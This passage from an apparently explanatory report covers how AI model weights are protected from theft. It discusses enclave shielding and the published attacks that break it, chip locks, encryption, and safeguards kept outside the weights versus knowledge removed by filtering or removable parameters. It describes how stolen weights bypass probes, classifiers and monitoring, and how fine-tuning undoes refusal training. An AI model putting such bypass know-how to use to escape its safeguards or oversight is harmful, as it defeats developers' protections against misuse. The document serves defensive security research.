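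Hiding more layers improves protection but loses the speed that was the reason for splitting the model. To match full protection against copying, the four adjustable methods had to run an average of between 82% and 95% of the computation inside the enclave. The amount was also hard to predict. Hiding the last layers of one model required 39% of the computation to run in the enclave for one set of pictures and 100% for another.

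Zhang and colleagues blame the practice of training the whole model on private data before deciding what to hide, because by then what it learned from that data is spread throughout the model. TEESlice instead starts with a public model, leaves it unchanged outside the enclave, and puts everything learned from private data into small added pieces inside. Only about 5% of the computation had to run in the enclave, and stolen copies were 1.23 times as accurate as those of a fully shielded model. TEESlice ran about 6 to 47 times as fast as a fully shielded model, but slower than an unprotected one.

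This design is sound for a company that adapts a free model to its own data. It offers much less to a leading developer, whose whole model is secret. Such a developer has no public base to leave outside the enclave, so protecting all the learned weights would mean putting nearly the entire model inside.

### Scrambled weights in 2025 and 2026

Later designs scramble the exposed weights and keep the means of unscrambling the results inside the enclave. Splitting the model is only worthwhile if the enclave does far less work than the graphics processor, so designers use simple scrambling, which researchers have repeatedly defeated.

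*Game of Arrows* (Wang et al., 2025) broke five such schemes and proposed a stronger one, ArrowCloak, which *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) then broke. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) broke a scheme protecting a large language model and found that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) found a weakness common to several schemes, including three published in 2025.

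| Study | Target | What the attackers recovered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saini and colleagues | LLaMA-3, 8 billion parameters | The secrets protecting one layer | About 6 minutes |
| Liu and colleagues | Three text and image classifiers | Copies that agreed with the originals on 94.4 to 99.5% of inputs, with accuracy within 1.6 points | 11.5 seconds for one text model, with no questions to the original |
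| Zhou and colleagues | Four models of up to 1.5 billion parameters | Copies 1.45 times as accurate as under full protection, against 1.46 with no protection | Task data equal to 1% of the training set |

The costs are tiny compared with the cost of training a model. Stronger scrambling can work, but it removes most of the savings in the enclave's computation. When Liu and colleagues strengthened ArrowCloak far enough, the copy of a text classifier with two possible answers agreed with the original on only 48% of inputs, no better than random guessing. The enclave then had to do about as much arithmetic as if it had run all the protected multiplications itself. Zhou and colleagues propose an improvement that needs less computation and made copies as poor, on average, as those made when the model is fully protected. They tested it only against their existing attack and do not claim that it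 would withstand one designed to defeat it.

Most of these attacks start from a public version of the model, which a thief would not have if a company had trained the model in secret. Saini and colleagues did not need one, so keeping the base model secret is not a dependable defence. They trace the weakness to the enclave's reuse of a small stock of secret numbers prepared in advance. Making new ones for each calculation would be too slow.

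These attacks do not defeat accelerators with their own enclaves, which Zhou and colleagues did not study. A developer with such chips in its data centres has little reason to use partial shielding. Partial shielding remains tempting for phones and older machines, but their designers should assume that a thief can use everything outside the enclave.

### Models that work only on certain chips

A developer can also tie a model to a type of chip, or even to a single chip. Clifford and colleagues tested "soft" locks, which make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware, and "hard" locks, which make it useless there.

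Soft locks rely on some chips handling certain number formats, or models with many zero weights, more efficiently than others. The team retrained models to stay accurate in an approved format and fail in others. One image classifier kept its 76% accuracy in the approved format but fell to about 1% in the wrong one. In some cases, about five passes of further training through the data restored most of the lost accuracy, while models with other settings never fully recovered. In some set-ups, a method that needs much less computation also restored a good deal of it. A thief can instead imitate the missing chip feature in software, which roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Since a thief may need only one server to run a stolen model, making up for the lost speed might mean renting a second.

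A hard lock scrambles the weights with a fingerprint taken from the chip, such as the exact number of clock cycles it takes to do a fixed calculation. A small image classifier scored 95.4% with the right fingerprint and 10% with a wrong one, the same as guessing among ten categories. The lock unscrambles the weights only when the model loads, so it does not slow down the answers.

The strength of a hard lock depends on how many fingerprints are possible. The clock fingerprint has at most 20 bits, or about a million values. For the small classifier, each guess took up to 2.7 seconds of processor time, depending on the scrambling method:

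Time to try every fingerprint = 2.7 × 2^20 seconds, or about 33 days

A hundred processors could do this in eight hours. Guessing would take longer for a large model, because the thief has to run the model to check each guess. Fingerprints based on tiny manufacturing differences in a chip's memory can be longer than 256 bits, which makes guessing infeasible.

A thief may not need to guess, though, because chips of the same model share a clock fingerprint, which the thief could measure on a rented chip. Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to approved hardware from their analysis and say that none of their locks provides security on its own. A fingerprint unique to one chip prevents this, but the owner then needs a separately locked copy for every chip and loses the use of that copy if the chip fails. Some fingerprints also change with software updates, and the team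 estimates error rates of about 5% for two of its three types. A company running thousands of chips would find ordinary encryption and a key service easier to manage.

### Judging a design

A claim that stolen weights "will not run" can be checked by asking what the file lacks, what it would cost to rebuild the missing part, and who could get both the file and that part.

| Design | What the stolen file lacks | Cost of rebuilding it | Who could get both parts |
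|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with a key service | The key | Infeasible unless the encryption fails | Someone who controls both the storage and the key rules |
| Secret sharing | Enough of the other shares | No cheaper than training a new model | Someone with access to enough sites, or to the place where the shares meet |
| Some layers in an enclave | A fraction of the learned weights | Often under 1% of the training data | Someone with access to the full model from training |
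| Scrambled weights with an enclave | The means of unscrambling | Seconds to minutes in some tests | Someone with access to the full model from training |
| A chip lock | The fingerprint | Weeks of processor time for a short one, infeasible for a long one | Someone who can run programs on an approved chip |

Encryption comes out best in the table, with the key kept inside the enclave and a backup key split among people at several sites so that no one person can recover it. A developer that uses this design should put most of its remaining effort into protecting the servers where the weights are readable. It will also need other defences against distillation, which does not require the weight file.

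## Removing dangerous abilities from the weights themselves

Ordinary power-reactor fuel can run a reactor but cannot be used in a bomb. Stolen AI weights would be similarly limited if the model could do everyday work but lacked the abilities a thief would most want to misuse, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic blocks these uses of its strongest public model with separate software, which would not be included if someone copied the weights.

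### Safeguards outside the weights

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*). The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the detailed safety report on the release, calls the safeguards the only difference between the two (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

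The company explained where the safeguards sit when it released the previous version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that they share "identical model weights", and describes how Fable blocks hacking in two stages:

1. A detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything related to hacking.
2. A separate language model examines the flagged conversations and, taking the probe's verdict into account, decides whether to block them.

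On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead, so Fable 5.1 is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8.

A thief would not have to run either stage. The probe reads the model's internals, but the model works without it, and Anthropic switched these safeguards off for its own hacking tests. In one test, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into full working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, though the test left out some of the browser's other defences. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards, so anyone who stole the weights behind Fable 5.1 would have Mythos 5.1. The same is very probably true of version 5.2, which is also one model with two sets of safeguards.

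Stolen weights could also be run without account checks or monitoring. Anthropic keeps records of all traffic on these models for 30 days to help it detect attacks. It suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time after launching them in June 2026, but this would not have affected a stolen copy.

The outside safeguards can still work well against customers. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a general method of getting past its safeguards, although the AI Security Institute made some progress towards one. These results are little help in judging what someone could do with stolen weights.

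Refusal training changes the weights, so a stolen copy would still have it, but it is often easy to undo. A thief might also find a version without it, because Anthropic's training process produces a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Ensuring that the model lacks the dangerous ability altogether would be a more durable defence.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous facts by removing them from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on the full data and the others on data without text on potentially dangerous biology.

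The filter had two stages. The first flagged documents with at least two suspicious terms from a keyword list, and nearly 92% of documents passed without further checks. In the second, a small language model classified the flagged documents. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase.

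O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing scores 25%. To prevent such shortcuts, the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model judged each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no measurable loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

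The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. The filtered models resisted this for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of text on the forbidden subjects, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. It soon failed even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on those articles had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

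Each attempt at fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, so a shortage of chips would not prevent fine-tuning on this scale. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and the researchers think a thief might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to collect suitable material. Those requirements would stop most amateurs and small-time criminals, but not an intelligence agency.

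The experiment is good evidence for small models and factual knowledge. But the models were less capable than others of their size and had not been trained to follow instructions or carry out long tasks. An attempt to strengthen the protection by teaching the filtered models false biology failed, and often raised their scores.

Several leading developers have said that they filter dangerous material, but when O'Brien and colleagues wrote, none had said precisely what it removed or how well the filtering worked. Anthropic's system card for version 5.1 mentions filtering only in general terms. The company still judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so its filtering had not removed that ability from the weights.

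### Putting knowledge in removable parameters

Filters remove some harmless text and miss some dangerous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when O'Brien's classifier is set to catch 98% of the dangerous documents, only 44% of what it flags is dangerous, so more than half of the removed text is harmless. A less sensitive filter would keep more of the harmless text but also let more dangerous material through.

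Shilov and colleagues keep all the text and try to control where the model stores what it learns. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, works like this:

1. The developer reserves a small share of the parameters in each layer for the unwanted subject.
2. When the model reads text labelled as being about that subject, training changes only the reserved parameters.
3. For some of the text on other subjects, the developer switches the reserved parameters off, so the model learns to manage without them.
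4. The model trains normally on the remaining text, which may include dangerous passages that nobody labelled.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

In practice, most of the dangerous knowledge in step 4's unlabelled passages seems to go to the reserved parameters rather than spread through the whole model. Once those parameters specialise in a subject, new text about it mainly changes them.

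The team first measured this with simple stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. It left 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the rest of the model. That share fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

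A more realistic test used a model with 254 million parameters and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which about 137 million (3.7%) came from biology articles. After removing the biology, the team measured how much biology text it took to restore the model's original biology performance. For comparison, they also tested RMU, a method of suppressing knowledge after training.

| Method | Biology text needed to restore performance | Share of the original biology text |
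|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens | About 10% |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million | 62% |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million | 67% |
| Removable parameters | 92 million | 67% |

Removing the parameters was about as hard to reverse as strict filtering, and the model kept more of its knowledge of related subjects than with filtering. To undo the removal, a thief would have to repeat about two thirds of the biology training. Even counting the other text the team mixed in, this is only about 5% of the training for the whole model. The thief would still save the other 95%, much as a state that starts with 20% enriched uranium saves most of the work of reaching weapon grade.

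Shilov and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept. Their models were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so the team measured how well the models predicted biology text. Biology probably also makes up a larger share of Wikipedia than dangerous material does of a normal training set. Leakage fell as model size increased, which is encouraging, but these models were thousands of times smaller than the trillion-parameter models that companies now run.

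One training run can also produce two versions of a model, a full one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. This would improve on the arrangement for Fable and Mythos, because the public servers would hold only the reduced weights. The developer would still have to protect the full version, but could keep it on far fewer machines. A thief could run the reduced version normally, unlike a locked file, but it would lack the deleted knowledge.

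### Training weights to resist fine-tuning

Some researchers have tried to protect finished models by training them so that later fine-tuning fails to undo their safeguards. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) developed TAR, which includes simulated attacks in the training. They used it both to restrict knowledge about weapons and to preserve refusals of harmful requests, and concluded that it was the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they tried.

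Later tests cast doubt on this conclusion. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Qi and colleagues tested TAR later in 2024 and found that it did not reliably resist fine-tuning. It also made the models' writing much less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Che and colleagues found the same in a separate evaluation in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it took a lot of computing power to run and was "delicate".

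Work by Jain and colleagues in 2023 suggests why this approach is difficult. They found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place. If a safeguard is only a wrapper, more fine-tuning can remove it. Filtering avoids this problem because there is no hidden knowledge to uncover, so the thief has to teach the model the subject from the beginning.

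The history of TAR also shows how much a claim of resistance depends on who chooses the attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that researchers had proposed dozens of defences without a common way to compare them, and it provides one. It runs nine kinds of attack against 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. A developer that wants credit for tamper resistance should at least pass a shared test like this, and should also let outsiders design new attacks.

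### Supplying the missing facts

A model can use facts it never learned if someone includes them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect removable parameters to have the same weakness.

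*Deep Ignorance* points out that a thief who can find the right document could read it without a model. That is a fair answer for a single fact, but it is less convincing when a model can explain a difficult paper to a beginner or combine the findings of many papers. Anthropic says Fable 5 can stay focused across millions of tokens, so a thief could give a model of that kind a large collection of documents. Filtering is therefore most useful for information that is hard to find, and adds much less protection when the facts are easy to find online.

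### Skills with good and bad uses

Hacking ability is harder to remove than a set of biological facts because it depends on the same understanding of software that makes a model a good programmer. Fable 5.1 lets any user search for security flaws in source code, which mostly helps the people who maintain the program. It blocks the same search in compiled programs because attackers more often work without the source code. A classifier can tell the two apart from the request, but it would be much harder to delete one ability from the weights and keep the other.

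Scientific skill can pose the same problem. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The model did better than specialised protein models, although nobody had trained it specifically for this task. Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. It did not repeat the test with a filtered model, so it is unclear how much biology the developer would have to remove to prevent this, though removing a short list of facts would probably not be enough.

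O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, or tendencies such as using toxic language or going along with harmful requests. In other teams' experiments, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies. Hacking isn't clearly one or the other, but it draws on so much ordinary programming text that it seems poorly suited to filtering.

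Criminals who steal a model will often want it for hacking or fraud, where theft is most likely to be profitable, but the best experiments on removing abilities concern biology. A developer could remove specialised weapons knowledge and still have a model well worth stealing.

### What legitimate users lose

The available measurements cover different things, so they can't be added up or ranked, but they do show who bears the cost:

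| Approach | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Classifiers around Fable 5 | A weaker model stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions |
| Filtering by O'Brien and colleagues | 8 to 9% of documents removed in the strictest version, with no measurable loss outside biology |
| Removable parameters | As much general performance as 5 to 6% of the training compute would provide |
| TAR | Less fluent writing and weaker unrelated abilities |

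Some people lose more than the average. At launch, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, so a biologist lost far more than a typical user. Filtering has a similar effect. In the Wikipedia experiment, both filtered models were better on general subjects than the unfiltered one, because they were trained with the same amount of computing on less varied text. But removing the biology articles made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science, and removing those subjects as well did more damage.

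One advantage of outside safeguards is that a developer can adjust them after release. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% by August 2026 to reduce false alarms. It still barred risky work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A developer that had filtered out the knowledge would have needed to train the model again, and Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that teaching a subject late may work less well than including it from the start.

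O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a filtered model together with a database of the missing information. The model could look up what a vetted biologist needs. This relies on the model's ability to learn from information in its prompt, which also makes filtering easier to get around. The developer would have to guard the database as well, but someone who stole only the weights would not have it.
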